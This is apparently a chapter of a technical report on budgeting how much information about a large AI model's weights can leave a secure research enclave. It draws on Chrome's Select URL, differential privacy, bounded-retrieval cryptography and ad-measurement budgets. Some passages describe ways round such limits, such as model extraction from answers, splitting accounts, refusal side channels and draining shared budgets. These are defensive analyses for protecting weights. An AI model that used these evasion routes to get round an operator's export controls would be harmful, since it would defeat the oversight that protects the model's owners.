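Google built a ledger of this kind into its Chrome browser to protect people's browsing data. Companies whose content appears on many websites, such as advertisers, could save data about a user in a part of the browser called Shared Storage. A feature called Select URL then let a company's code read that data and choose one of up to eight web addresses to display, such as eight versions of an advert. The surrounding page could not see the choice, but if the user clicked through to a new page, the address could reveal the choice to that new page.

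The feature's design document, *selectURL API Explainer*, counts each choice as log₂ of the number of addresses, in bits, because that is the most the choice could reveal. A company could offer eight addresses ending in 000, 001 and so on up to 111, and have its code pick the one that matches the first three bits of the user's identity. A choice among eight addresses therefore counted as 3 bits, even when the company was only rotating adverts.

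Each site had an allowance of 12 bits in any 24 hours. Chrome checked what remained every time a site asked for a choice but deducted bits only when the user followed the link, since that was when the information could get out. The remaining allowance was 12 bits minus the last 24 hours' deductions, so four clicks on eight-way choices, at three bits each, used it up.

When a site had too little budget left, Chrome displayed the first address on the list and deducted 1 bit if the user followed it. Chrome may have deducted the bit because receiving the default address can reveal that the budget has run out, which depends on what the user did earlier.

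Chrome also limited each page load to 6 bits per site and 12 bits across all the sites with content on the page. It needed these limits because it still allowed less isolated frames and detailed reports on individual events, through which a choice could leak before any click. Two eight-way choices would use up a site's 6 bits, so two sites could use up the page's 12 bits and leave none for a third.

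Companies found the page limit restrictive. In *Intent to Ship*, Smith Barnes (2024) announced a remedy called saved queries. A company could name a choice, and later requests under that name on the same page returned the same position in the list, even if the list contained different addresses. Karlin (2024) explained that repeating an answer reveals nothing new, so Chrome counted it only once against both page limits. The exemption did not apply to the daily budget. An enclave can use the same rule when a researcher asks for another copy of a file that has already left, as long as the gate confirms that the copies are identical and still counts the bits that the timing can carry.

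Chrome also closed several other ways for information to leak. Select URL returned a placeholder immediately, so the page could not learn anything from how long the code took to run. If the code failed, Chrome displayed the default address. Code inside a nested frame could not use the feature. Otherwise, it could have added a few more bits to an address that already carried some, then done the same in a frame nested inside that one.

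At first, each origin, an exact web address prefix such as https://ads.shop.example, had its own budget. MDN's *WorkletSharedStorage*, a reference page for web developers, still describes the budget this way. Google's *Select URL overview* lists budgets for whole sites, such as shop.example, as available from version 119 of Chrome. The owner of a domain can create as many subdomains as it likes, so with 50 subdomains it would have had 600 bits a day under origin budgets, rather than the 12 it gets under a site budget. Companies also had to enrol before they could use the feature, which made it harder to collect budgets by registering many separate domains.

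The daily budget limited the rate of leakage, but there was no lifetime limit. It takes 33 bits to single out one person among 8 billion. At 3 bits a click and four clicks a day, a site could in principle collect that many bits in three days, if the destination pages could tell that the clicks came from the same person.

In October 2025, Google's *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* announced the retirement of Shared Storage and several other privacy features, and gave low adoption as one reason. Smith Barnes (2025), in *Intent To Deprecate and Remove*, added that Chrome had decided to keep third-party cookies, which already let companies do most of the same things, and that no other browser had shown interest. Use of Select URL had fallen from 6.24% of page loads to 4.51%. None of the reasons given concerned how Chrome counted bits. Chrome deprecated Shared Storage in version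 144 and planned to remove it in version 150. In June 2026, Smith Barnes proposed removing the code in version 152 instead and leaving a stub so that pages still calling the feature would not break. Chrome Platform Status, which tracks changes to the browser, lists the removal under version 153.

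## Does the accounting of differential privacy fit?

Differential privacy is the most developed theory of how small leaks add up. Statistical offices and companies use it to publish results from personal data, and its theorems cover budgets, running totals and rules for when to stop. Under one of these theorems, if every result contains enough random noise, the total leak can grow with roughly the square root of the number of results, so a budget lasts far longer than it would if the leaks were simply added. That would appeal to an enclave operator with only 25 GB to give out.

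### How noise hides one record

Suppose a register holds the medical records of 10,000 patients, and a researcher wants to publish how many have diabetes. Someone who knows 9,999 of the records could use an exact count to work out whether the last patient has diabetes, so a program adds random noise to the count first. Differential privacy measures how well the noise hides a single record.

Two registers are neighbours if they differ in at most one record. A program *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours *x* and *x*′ and every set *S* of possible results,

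Pr[*M*(*x*) in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x*′) in *S*] + δ

When ε is small, e^ε is close to 1, so changing one patient's record hardly changes the chance of any result. The number δ allows for rare failures. When δ is zero, researchers call the guarantee pure differential privacy.

One patient can change the count by at most 1. Adding noise with an average size of 1/ε, drawn from the Laplace distribution (a symmetric curve with a sharp peak), is enough to hide that change. At ε = 0.01, the published count is off by 100 patients on average, or one percentage point. An observer who started with even odds that a certain patient has diabetes can end up at most 50.25% sure.

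The guarantee also still holds after later processing. Anything computed from the published count, without going back to the register, reveals no more about a patient than the count did.

### Basic and advanced composition

Composition theorems give the ε for several releases together. Basic composition adds up the ε values and the δ values. For 10,000 releases at ε = 0.01, the total ε is 100, which guarantees almost no protection, since a factor of e^100 can turn even odds into near certainty.

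Basic composition assumes that every result shifts the observer's odds as far as possible in the same direction. But the noise pushes some results one way and some the other, and most of these shifts cancel. Advanced composition takes this into account. As Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, state it, *k* releases with the same ε and no δ of their own have a combined

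ε_total = *k* × ε × (e^ε − 1) + ε × √(2 × *k* × ln(1/δ))

The first term is the small drift that remains after the shifts cancel. The second covers the random spread, which grows with the square root of *k*. The bound requires a δ above zero to allow for the chance that unusually many shifts go the same way.

With *k* = 10,000, ε = 0.01 and δ = one in a million, the first term is 1.01 and the second is 5.26, so the total is about 6.3 instead of 100. This is a real limit, though it still allows an observer to go from 50% confidence to about 99.8%.

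| Releases at ε = 0.01 | Basic composition | Advanced composition, δ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 6.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 153 |

By a million releases, the drift is the larger term, and it grows in proportion to *k*. The saving also depends on each release having a small ε. At ε = 1, the drift alone comes to 1.72 per release, more than the 1 per release that plain addition gives.

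### Privacy filters and odometers

These theorems let the analyst choose each question after seeing earlier answers, but the analyst must fix the number of questions and the ε of each one in advance. That condition rarely holds in research. Rogers and colleagues give the example of an analyst who keeps asking questions and getting noisy answers until one exceeds a threshold. Nobody knows beforehand how many questions that will take, so no fixed ε describes the process.

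"Privacy Odometers and Filters: Pay-as-you-Go Composition" defines two tools for this case. A privacy filter has a budget fixed in advance and halts the analysis before the privacy loss exceeds it, except with a small probability. A privacy odometer has no fixed budget and instead gives a running upper limit on the loss. With high probability, that limit is correct after every release.

Adding up the ε values actually used is valid for both filters and odometers, but putting them into the advanced composition formula is not. Rogers and colleagues found a filter that matches advanced composition except for larger constants. They also proved that an odometer must sometimes do slightly worse, but need not be worse by more than a factor of the square root of log log *n* for a dataset with *n* records. An odometer does worse because the analyst can stop when the results happen to have revealed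 more than usual.

Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, removed the larger constants from the filter. Their filter keeps a sum of the squares of all ε values, including that of the next request, and allows the request as long as

√(2 × ln(1/δ) × Σε²) + ½ × Σε²

stays within the budget. For the 10,000 releases, the sum of squares is 1 and the formula gives 5.76. That is lower than 6.3 because it uses a sharper version of advanced composition, which gives the same 5.76 when the analyst fixes everything in advance. Choosing the amounts along the way therefore costs almost nothing.

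Smith and Thakurta (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition for Gaussian Differential Privacy*, proved a similar result for a variant suited to bell-shaped noise. This variant describes each release by a number μ, the distance between two standard bell curves that are as easy to tell apart as the release's outputs with and without one person's data. Their filter adds up the squares of μ and compares the sum with a threshold. Again, choosing each release in light of earlier ones does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

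More exact accounting can fail when an analyst chooses a release after seeing an earlier result. It records a curve for each release instead of one number, showing how likely small and large privacy losses are, and this usually lets more releases fit into the same budget. Suppose either of two possible second releases would fit the budget after the first, one with frequent small losses and the other with rare large ones. An analyst who chooses between them based on the first result can combine the worst parts of both curves and exceed the budget. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) constructs a counterexample from such a choice.

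Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* that exact accounting is safe for every budget only if any two totals can be ranked, with one at least as leaky as the other throughout. Nearly all realistic sets of releases fail this condition. For the version in common use, however, the true ε and δ exceed the budget by a factor that grows only slowly with the number of rounds and with 1/ε and 1/δ.

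An export ledger that counts bits avoids the problem, because any two bit counts can be compared. The counting bound already covers researchers who choose later exports based on earlier ones, and 60 people working at once. Differential privacy needed separate theorems for parallel work, and *Concurrent Composition for Interactive Differential Privacy with Adaptive Privacy-Loss Parameters* (2023) covers overlapping sessions in which analysts choose their ε values as they go.

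### If neighbours differ in one training record

The operator has to decide which inputs count as neighbours before applying this accounting to weights. The mathematics leaves the choice open. *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions* (2023) extends the composition rules to other definitions of neighbours, and the results of Regehr and colleagues hold for any pair of inputs.

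In machine learning, neighbours are usually two training sets that differ in one record. Suppose a developer adds noise during training so that the finished weights satisfy ε = 1. The weights then reveal little about any one record in the training data. But running the model, reading its activations and copying the file are all post-processing, which adds nothing to ε, so ε would still be 1 even if a thief took all 2,000 GB of weights.

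Under this reading, differential privacy protects the people or companies whose data went into the model. An enclave may need such an account if exports could expose private documents, but it would still need a separate ledger for the weights.

### If neighbours differ in one weight

The operator could instead treat each weight as a record, so that neighbours are two models that differ in one of their trillion weights. The guarantee then hides the value of any single weight from someone who knows all the others. *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint* (2016) shows that differential privacy is equivalent to a limit on how much information the output gives about one entry to someone who knows the rest.

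A thief wants all the weights, so the limits on single weights must add up to a useful limit on the whole file. Changing one weight multiplies the probability of a result by at most e^ε, so changing all *n* weights, one after another, multiplies it by at most e^(ε*n). From this, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) derives a limit of 1.44 × ε × *n* bits on the information about the whole dataset, where 1.44 is the base-2 logarithm of e.

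For a trillion weights and the total ε of 100 from the 10,000 releases, the limit is 144 trillion bits, or about 18,000 GB. The whole file is only 2,000 GB, so this limit rules nothing out. It falls to the size of the file at ε = 11 and to 250 GB, the size of the smallest useful copy, at ε = 1.4. To keep the limit at 25 GB, the operator would have to hold the total ε for all exports over 24 months to 0.14.

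Such a small total is hardly practical. One weight can change to any 16-bit value, and an extreme value in the wrong place could ruin the model's answers. The noise would have to hide the difference between a working model and a broken one, which would make the results useless for research.

*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) cites a tighter limit for statistically independent entries, which is that pure differential privacy reveals at most 0.72 × ε² × *n* bits on average. At ε = 0.1, that would be 0.9 GB instead of 18 GB. But training adjusts all the weights together, so an operator can't assume they are independent.

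Advanced composition doesn't help either, because it needs a δ above zero. *Lower bounds in differential privacy* (2011) shows that the guarantee then implies no useful limit on how much is revealed about the whole dataset, even for a tiny ε and an exponentially small δ. The 2023 paper proves a limit for entries that are random yes-or-no values but notes that none is possible for unrestricted entries.

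### If any two sets of weights are neighbours

The strictest choice is to treat any two possible sets of weights as neighbours. Differential privacy then limits what a result reveals about the weights as a whole, which is at least what we want to limit.

An exact result does not satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε. Suppose the model scores 91.3% on a benchmark, and some other set of weights would score 91.4%. The probability of the result "91.3%" is 1 for the first set and 0 for the second, and no finite ε satisfies 1 ≤ e^ε × 0. So ε is infinite for nearly every table, chart and activation file that researchers want to export. A table of 500 accuracies to four decimals has an infinite ε, although it can carry at most 6,644 bits.

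If a trusted program adds noise, ε can be finite, and it converts into bits. Take any program with pure differential privacy at level ε, and choose one set of weights, *w*₀, for comparison. For every result *y* and every set of weights *w*,

Pr(*y* | *w*) ≤ e^ε × Pr(*y* | *w*₀)

This also holds for the weights that make *y* most likely. Adding over all results gives

Σ max Pr(*y* | *w*) ≤ e^ε × Σ Pr(*y* | *w*₀) = e^ε

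because the probabilities of all results under *w*₀ add up to 1. The base-2 logarithm of the left side is the maximal leakage, so the program leaks at most log₂ e^ε bits, which is 1.44 × ε. *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) made the same kind of connection earlier, using ε to limit both the average information in a noisy answer and its min-entropy leakage.

Dividing the lifetime total of 200 billion bits by 1.44 gives an ε of about 140 billion. In work on personal data, an ε of 10 counts as weak protection, and 140 billion would be absurd. For weights, this ε is the 200-billion-bit limit expressed in a different unit.

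Adding noise also works poorly here. In the patient register, one record moves the share of diabetics by at most one ten-thousandth, so a little noise hides it. Changing the whole set of weights can move a test score from 0% to 100%, so at ε = 0.01 the noise would be 100 times as large as the full range of scores. Cutting the average error to one percentage point takes an ε of 100, which counts as up to 144 bits, whereas rounding the score to a whole percentage counts as 6.66 bits.

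Part of that 144 comes from the conversion. With an average error of one point, the sum in the formula for maximal leakage is 51, so the noisy score leaks only about 5.7 bits. The leakage of a program that adds noise should therefore be calculated directly.

Advanced composition cannot safely stretch the budget for noisy answers, because it uses a positive δ, and the proof that converts ε into a limit on leaked bits needs δ to be zero. Suppose a trusted program answers 10,000 questions, each about a different bit of the weights, and randomises the answers so that each is right only 50.25% of the time. Each answer has an ε of 0.01. Basic composition gives a total ε of 100, which is multiplied by 1.44 to give a limit of 144 bits. Advanced composition gives a total ε of 6.3, which would convert to 9 bits. The true maximal leakage is 72 bits, because the answers multiply the chance of guessing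 all 10,000 bits correctly by 1.005 to the power of 10,000, or about 2⁷².

Average leakage does grow slowly, as advanced composition suggests. If the bits are random, a thief with those answers can expect to guess 5,025 of them correctly instead of 5,000, and learns about 0.2 bits of information on average. But a small δ can allow a disastrous leak. A program that releases the entire weights file one time in a million, and a blank page otherwise, satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = one in a million. Its average leak is 2 MB, which would fit easily into the budget, but its maximal leakage is the whole file less about 20 bits.

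| Part of differential privacy | Use in an export ledger |
|---|---|
| Recording a charge for every release | Carries over, with the charge in bits |
| Adding up charges when researchers choose requests as they go | Carries over |
| Refusing a request that would exceed the budget | Carries over |
| No added leakage from later processing | Carries over, if the processing does not use the weights again |
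| Slow growth of the total through noise | Does not carry over, because most exports are exact and a total in maximal leakage leaves no room for δ |
| A small ε as a sign of safety | Does not carry over, because useful research takes billions of bits |

Under differential privacy's rule on later processing, a thief who repairs a damaged copy with public training data learns nothing more about the original weights, but the copy may still become much more useful.

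### Queries priced by privacy cost

The closest published use of privacy accounting against model theft defends a service that answers queries against model extraction, in which a thief sends the service many inputs and trains an imitation on its answers. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a defense that makes users spend computing time to get answers, with more time required for queries that cause greater privacy loss.

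To estimate the privacy loss from each query, the owner trains up to 250 separate models, called teachers, on parts of its training data. The loss is low if nearly all the teachers agree on the answer, because the answer then depends little on any one part of the data, and high if they disagree. The service keeps a running total for each user and compares it with the expected total for an ordinary user after the same number of queries. The user must solve a puzzle before seeing the answer, and the puzzle gets exponentially harder as the gap between the two totals grows.

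The tests used small image classifiers. The results below are for CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and show the accuracy of a new model trained on the answers. The original model's accuracy was 95.6%.

| User | Queries | Privacy cost | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 9,000 | 25,147 | 148 s | 182 s | 65.7% |
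| Thief with similar pictures (MixMatch) | 8,000 | 22,378 | 132 s | 163 s | 91.7% |
| Thief with pictures from another collection (Knockoff) | 9,000 | 29,584 | 148 s | 23,921 s | 64.0% |
| The same, with more queries | 30,000 | 98,355 | 494 s | 86,185 s | 87.8% |
| Thief with artificial pictures (DataFree) | 20 million | 71.4 million | 322,000 s | 2,950,000 s | 87.2% |

The puzzles work well against thieves who have to use unusual pictures. The Knockoff thief with 9,000 queries waited more than six and a half hours for answers that had previously taken two and a half minutes. But the most successful thief, MixMatch, waited less than three minutes and had a lower total privacy loss than the ordinary user, though both averaged about 2.8 per query. MixMatch did better because it needed fewer queries and also trained on 8,000 further pictures without labels. On the two other image sets in the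 main comparison, it again produced a more accurate copy than the ordinary user with a lower privacy loss.

Dziedzic and colleagues acknowledge that this attack is strong, but note that a thief may not be able to collect suitable pictures. They still conclude that privacy cost is a reliable sign of who is extracting more than expected. Their table supports that only for thieves with the wrong kind of data. This cost reflects how much an answer depends on parts of the training data, the first reading of "neighbouring", so it can stay low while a thief copies a model from answers on which every teacher agrees.

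PAC privacy, an alternative to differential privacy, sets a budget for mutual information, measured in nats of 1.44 bits each. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026) applies it to a model's answers. Earlier rules for an adaptive attacker either required heavy noise or let the bound grow with the square of the number of answers. With the paper's method, the noise is suited to the data and the amounts counted against the budget for each answer add up. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) extends the approach to text that a model writes piece by piece, where the secret stays the same throughout.

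Such a budget is closer to an export budget than ε is, because its charges add up and are amounts of information. But its guarantee requires a known probability distribution for the secret, and nobody has one for the weights of a large model. Mutual information is also an average, so the program that releases everything one time in a million would pass with a charge of 2 MB.

### The bounded-retrieval model

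Cryptographers have studied a problem that looks much more like the enclave's. Malicious software may run on a computer for months and send out any information about a secret key, but the connection is too slow, or too closely watched, for it to send much. In the bounded-retrieval model, the defender makes the key far larger than the total that could leak.

Alwen, Dodis and Wichs, in *Survey*, an overview of cryptography that tolerates leaks, describe the attacker's access as a series of requests. The attacker submits any program that computes one bit from the key, receives the answer, and may use it to choose the next program. After ℓ answers, all further requests go unanswered. This is a lifetime total with a stopping rule, and it needs neither noise nor any assumption about what the attacker wants to know. The guarantee is a subtraction:

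remaining uncertainty ≥ original uncertainty − ℓ

Uncertainty here means min-entropy, which is the chance of guessing the key in one try, expressed in bits. The inequality is the counting bound written in logarithms.

A key can stay safe after part of it leaks. Suppose the key consists of 1 TB of random bits. For each message, the computer picks 500 positions at random, reads those bits and mixes them into a short key for that message alone. A thief who has copied a tenth of the large key knows about a tenth of the 500 bits and has to guess the rest, so the thief gets each bit right with probability 0.55. The chance of getting all 500 right is 0.55⁵⁰⁰, or about 2⁻⁴³¹. Exporting a well-designed compressed summary instead can raise that chance to about 2⁻²⁷⁴, which is still negligible.

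Honest users read only 500 bits per message, so the huge key hardly slows them down. *Public-Key Encryption in the Bounded-Retrieval Model* presents the first public-key version, which can tolerate leaks of a few bits to many gigabytes by enlarging only the secret key. Champion, Waters and Wu (2025), in *Adaptively-Secure Big-Key Identity-Based Encryption*, address the practical problem of having to store the large key on every device.

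This is a better model for the ledger than differential privacy. It caps total leakage in bits over the life of the secret, allows exact answers and assumes no limit on the thief's ingenuity. It might also seem to offer a way to protect encryption keys, which are normally so short that a 25 GB budget cannot protect them. An operator could encrypt backups of the weights with a 1 TB key, so that 25 GB of exports would leave most of the key unknown.

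That works only if the leak occurs before the attacker sees the encrypted message, a limit that Alwen and colleagues point out for ordinary encryption in this model. A thief who has a copy of the backup and can still compute with the large key can work out the short key for that backup and export its 32 bytes, so the operator still has to keep researchers away from the large key.

### Why part of a model is worth more than part of a key

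The subtraction also holds for weights, but the starting figure is less certain. A cryptographer generates the key at random and so knows that 1 TB of key has 8 trillion bits of uncertainty. Weights come from training, often on public data with widely known methods, and nobody has measured how well an outsider could predict them. If the uncertainty in a useful copy is far below its size of 2 trillion bits, the estimate of 1.8 trillion bits left after 25 GB of exports is too high.

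Even an accurate figure for the remaining uncertainty would not show that the thief has failed. The encryption scheme fails if even one of the 500 bits is wrong, so a thief with half the key has almost nothing. But half of the weights file can be nearly as good as the whole, because a model usually tolerates lower precision and further training can repair some of the damage.

A thief may not need the weights either, because access to a model's answers is enough to approximate it or partly reconstruct it, according to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026). *Robust Privacy* (2026) tests a method that hides details in each answer, but acknowledges that the method does not directly counter copying from many answers together. The 8,000 labels in the MixMatch attack amount to 26,575 bits, or about 3.3 KB. The original classifier has roughly 21 million weights, which take up 85 MB at 32 bits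 each, so the labels that helped to imitate it were less than 1/25,000 of its size.

That ratio is weak evidence about large language models, because the thief already had the pictures and people could have labelled them by hand. But the operator should treat a collection of answers as another candidate for the smallest useful copy. If text compresses to a third of its size and a token takes up 4 bytes, 25 GB can hold about 19 billion tokens of the model's writing. A developer could train a small model on that much text inside the enclave and compare it with the best free one. If the small model is better, the true value of *S* is at most 25 GB, not 250 GB.

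In the bounded-retrieval model, a designer protects against a larger leak by making the key longer. A developer cannot protect an already trained model this way. If the developer padded the 2,000 GB file with another 2,000 GB of random numbers, a thief could leave the padding behind, and the smallest useful copy would still be 250 GB.

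## Whose account is charged

After assigning an export a charge in bits, the operator has to deduct it from an account. The natural choice is the account of the researcher who requested the file, since a personal allowance is easy to explain and plan around. But a thief needs the combined contents of many exports, which may be charged to different researchers. The operator can also keep accounts for projects, institutions and the whole group. The choice of account affects who reaches their limit first and how a dishonest party can get around it.

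### People, projects, institutions and everyone

Personal caps of 5 GB, with no common limit, would let 50 of the 60 researchers assemble the 250 GB copy. Dividing a 25 GB budget equally gives each researcher 417 MB and keeps total exports within 25 GB as long as the group stays the same. If 20 more researchers join on the same terms, the caps add up to 33 GB. Equal shares also reserve much of the budget for people who export only tables, and they prevent anyone from exporting a 1 GB file of activations.

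A project account ties the allowance to a stated purpose, so the operator can compare a study's planned exports with its actual exports. Researchers can evade the limit by registering one study as two. An institution account stops a large laboratory from taking most of the budget, but it makes colleagues who may never have met compete for the same allowance. The laboratory can evade this limit if its researchers take honorary posts elsewhere, or if it sets up a spin-off company with its own account.

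If everyone shares a single account, a thief gains nothing by recruiting people, opening new user accounts or switching employers, because every export counts against the same 25 GB. But a few people can use up the shared budget. If the only other limit is a personal cap of 2 GB, 13 researchers can exhaust it, and the other 47 have to stop work or manage without exports.

| Account | What it prevents | Who bears the cost | How a party gets round it |
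|---|---|---|---|
| Person | One researcher taking a large share | Anyone who needs one large file | Borrowed or false accounts |
| Project | Exports far beyond the stated plan | Studies that change direction | Splitting one study into several |
| Institution | One laboratory taking most of the budget | Unconnected colleagues in a large institution | Second affiliations, spin-offs |
| Everyone | A total above 25 GB | Whoever comes late | Only by routes that the ledger does not count |

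### What a personal cap does not limit

A recent result on advertising data suggests that a common account is needed even if researchers do not conspire. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies the Attribution API, a planned browser feature that lets advertisers measure whether people who saw an advert later bought something. The browser stores a record of the adverts a person has seen. When that person buys something, the browser sends out an encrypted contribution, and a separate service sums many of these and adds noise to the total. For each period, such as a week, the browser keeps a separate differential privacy budget for each querier, usually an advertiser.

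The designers already knew that advertisers who pool their results can learn more than one budget allows. Tholoniat and colleagues prove that separate budgets can fail even when advertisers don't pool their results. In their model, each querier has a budget of ε and chooses its next question using only its own earlier answers. New data may arrive between questions and, importantly, can depend on the answers that *all* the queriers received. For instance, a news site might show an advert for shoes or for hats depending on bids that both shops based on their earlier measurements.

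Under those assumptions, there is a way for data to arrive and for *n* + 1 queriers to behave such that the last querier's privacy loss is at least

ε + *n* × ε′

where ε′ is a positive number that depends only on ε. So the excess grows in proportion to the number of other queriers.

The proof constructs an example. The secret is whether one particular record is in an otherwise empty database. Each of the first *n* queriers spends its whole budget on a noisy count of the records. For every querier whose answer comes out above one half, one new record then enters the database. The last querier, which has spent nothing so far, now makes its own noisy count. If *p* = ½ × e^(−ε/2) is the chance that noise alone pushes an answer above one half, then

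ε′ = ln [(*p* + (1 − *p*) × e^ε) / (*p* × e^ε + 1 − *p*)]

At ε = 1, *p* is 0.30 and ε′ is 0.37. With 59 other queriers, an average of about 41 new records enter the database if the secret record is present and about 18 if it is absent. The noise in the last querier's answer has an average size of 1, so that querier can easily tell the two cases apart. Its privacy loss is at least 22.7, although its budget is 1.

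The queriers in this example never see one another's answers, but the data changes in response to those answers, and the last querier learns the others' findings from the data. Model weights normally stay fixed, so the theorem does not apply directly to an enclave where researchers only measure a model. It could apply if researchers train altered copies and let others study them, since a copy trained in response to earlier findings can encode those findings.

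A second theorem is closer to the enclave's situation, because it assumes fixed data and a shared limit on top of the separate budgets. Here, refusals leak the extra information. Suppose many queriers make a first measurement that uses little budget, and ask a follow-up question that uses much more only if the result is high. The follow-ups use up the shared budget, so a newcomer whose request is refused can infer that the first measurement was probably high. At ε = 1, the general bound requires at least 18 other queriers, and the excess again grows with their number.

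The proofs are in an appendix that was not peer-reviewed, though the first is short enough to check by hand. Both describe worst cases and do not show that ordinary use leaks this much. They also express leakage in ε, which is a poor unit for weights. But the problem does not depend on the unit, because a limit on one person's requests does not cover what reaches that person by another route.

In research, the main other route is publication. The model of Tholoniat and colleagues excludes deliberate sharing, but scientists are expected to share their results. They say separate budgets would work if each querier had an entirely separate stream of data and no shared limit could ever block a request. They consider this almost certainly unattainable on the web. In the invented enclave, meeting this condition would require 60 unrelated models.

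Sixty personal caps of 417 MB ensure that at most 25 GB leaves the enclave, however the researchers react to one another's work. But they don't limit each researcher to learning 417 MB about the weights, because each can also read everybody else's exports. For the same reason, an operator should not promise a developer that no single university will learn more than 2 GB.

A common budget avoids the problem because it limits what all the queriers learn together, so they can't exceed the limit by sharing information with each other. Tholoniat and colleagues prove that their global budget holds for any set of queriers, however new data depends on past answers. Their guarantee covers one browser's data from one period.

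The counting bound gives the enclave the same kind of protection in bits, as long as refusals are accounted for. If the gate sends refusal notices outside the enclave, a thief can send out a bit by choosing whether to provoke one with a request for a file that is too large. Each opportunity to do this has to be counted as a bit, so it is simpler to keep the notices inside.

W3C's *Attribution Level 1* (2026), the draft specification for the browser feature from the web's main standards body, treats a whole website as one party rather than treating each address prefix separately. This is because the parts of a site can exchange private information freely through cookies and could otherwise exceed their budgets. By the same reasoning, members of one laboratory who share a disk belong in one account, and so do all researchers who read one another's papers.

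### Fitting every export into all the accounts

Only the common account protects the weights, so the accounts below it ration the budget. The operator can nest the accounts and release a file only if it fits under the cap at every level. The caps might be 1 GB per person, 2 GB per project, 4 GB per institution and 25 GB for everyone combined. Chrome's Select URL feature nested its page limits similarly.

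The lower caps can add up to more than the total. Here the personal caps add up to 60 GB and the institutional caps to 48 GB, but the common cap still stops exports at 25 GB. This lets heavy users take what light users leave, within limits. Exhausting the common budget now takes at least 25 people from at least seven institutions, instead of 13 people from as few as three institutions.

The gate has to check all the balances and deduct from them in a single step. Suppose a researcher with 700 MB left requests a 600 MB file, when the project has 1.1 GB left and the institution has 500 MB. The gate should refuse the file and leave every balance unchanged. If it deducted from the accounts one at a time, the researcher and the project would each lose 600 MB for a file that never left. Tholoniat and colleagues identify the same flaw in budgets that are checked separately, and their system deducts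 from all the relevant budgets or from none.

Some people and projects do not fit neatly into the hierarchy. A workable rule is that, at each level, the charges for an export must add up to exactly the amount counted for that export. Involving more parties then cannot reduce the total charged, and no export is counted twice at the same level.

A researcher who works for both a university and a company could export under whichever has more allowance left. The operator can prevent this by having each project name its host institution before it starts and charging that institution for the project's exports. Charging both in full would also be safe, but a 600 MB file would then use up 1.2 GB of institutional allowances. If an institution that has used up its 4 GB sends staff to work under another institution's name, their exports count against the second institution's allowance, so that institution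 should have to agree first. A spin-off controlled by the same people should share its parent's account, because otherwise every new company would add another 4 GB.

When researchers change jobs, their personal export totals move with them. Someone who has exported 800 MB arrives at a new employer with 200 MB left, and the 800 MB also stays on the old institution's account. If departures restored an institution's allowance, it could export more by rotating its staff. A laboratory with five places that replaces everyone every six months would send 20 people through the enclave in 24 months. Their personal caps total 20 GB, but the institutional cap limits them to 4 GB.

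If three researchers from three institutions export a 900 MB file together, the common account is charged the full 900 MB, and each researcher and each institution can be charged a third of that. Charging each of them the full 900 MB would use up 2.7 GB of researcher allowances and 2.7 GB of institution allowances, which would discourage collaboration without protecting anything. Everyone who shares a charge should have to approve it, since otherwise a researcher could list colleagues as partners and use up their allowances.

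If the gate requires equal shares, a partner that has used up its budget can block a joint export. Big Bird has a similar drawback. If one of several advertising sites has used up its budget, the system drops all the data from that period, including data from sites with budget left. In the enclave, the other partners can cover the missing share if they have enough budget left.

Even with personal caps, 25 people could use up the whole allowance in the first month and leave nothing for latecomers. To prevent this, the operator can reserve a minimum for each person. Reserving 200 MB for each of the 60 researchers sets aside 12 GB and leaves a shared pool of 13 GB. If the personal cap is still 1 GB, each person can draw up to 800 MB from the pool, so 17 people could empty it. Everyone else could still export 200 MB, enough for the activations of about 6,000 tokens at one layer or for about 240,000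 compact tables. The reserve for any new researcher has to come out of the pool.

### When users exhaust the common budget

On the open web, an attacker can easily sabotage others by exhausting a shared budget. Tholoniat and colleagues describe a malicious site that registers adverts under many domain names it owns, then redirects a visitor through those domains. Each domain requests a measurement and uses its own allowance. With enough domains, one visit can use up the browser's global budget for the period, and a genuine shop the visitor goes to later receives empty reports.

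An enclave has far fewer users, but this problem can arise there even without a saboteur. If researchers expect the budget to run out, each has a reason to export early and take more than necessary. A group might also want to stop a rival from checking its results.

Tholoniat and colleagues reject several simple defences, for reasons that mostly also apply to the enclave. Limiting the number of requests works badly because requests differ widely in how much they consume. In the enclave, an 831-byte table and a 1 GB activation file would each count as one export. A cap on consumption over a short window, like any rate cap, is weak against an attacker who can wait. Limiting how much each user action, such as a click, can consume still lets a popular site drain the budget through repeated visits.

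Big Bird instead gives a quota from the global budget to each site that shows adverts and each site where people buy things. Measuring a purchase uses some of both quotas. A third rule allows one user action to bring in only two or three sites, so an attacker who owns thousands of domains also needs many real people to click on them. The number and size of the site quotas the attacker has opened limit how much it can drain from one browser.

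The designers base the sizes on an estimate of honest use. They decide how many advertisers and advertising sites a typical browser has to serve, then make the global budget large enough for them. In an earlier version of the tests, covering every browser in the sample took a global ε of 98, while covering 95% of them took only 8. An enclave operator has to start instead from the total, which is set by the size of the smallest useful copy, and fit the quotas within it.

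Tholoniat and colleagues tested the system on real traffic from Criteo, an advertising company, rebuilt to represent 1.4 million devices. They added a simulated attacker who controlled the ten busiest sites and, by default, 25 domains. The table gives the median error in honest advertisers' measurements. An error of about 5% is normal because the tests set the privacy noise to produce it.

| Defence and attacker | Median error |
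|---|---|
| Separate budgets only, no global budget | 5.2% |
| Global budget without quotas | 48.5% |
| Big Bird, attacker who picks domains at random | 5.4% |
| Big Bird, attacker who knows every remaining quota | 28.6% |

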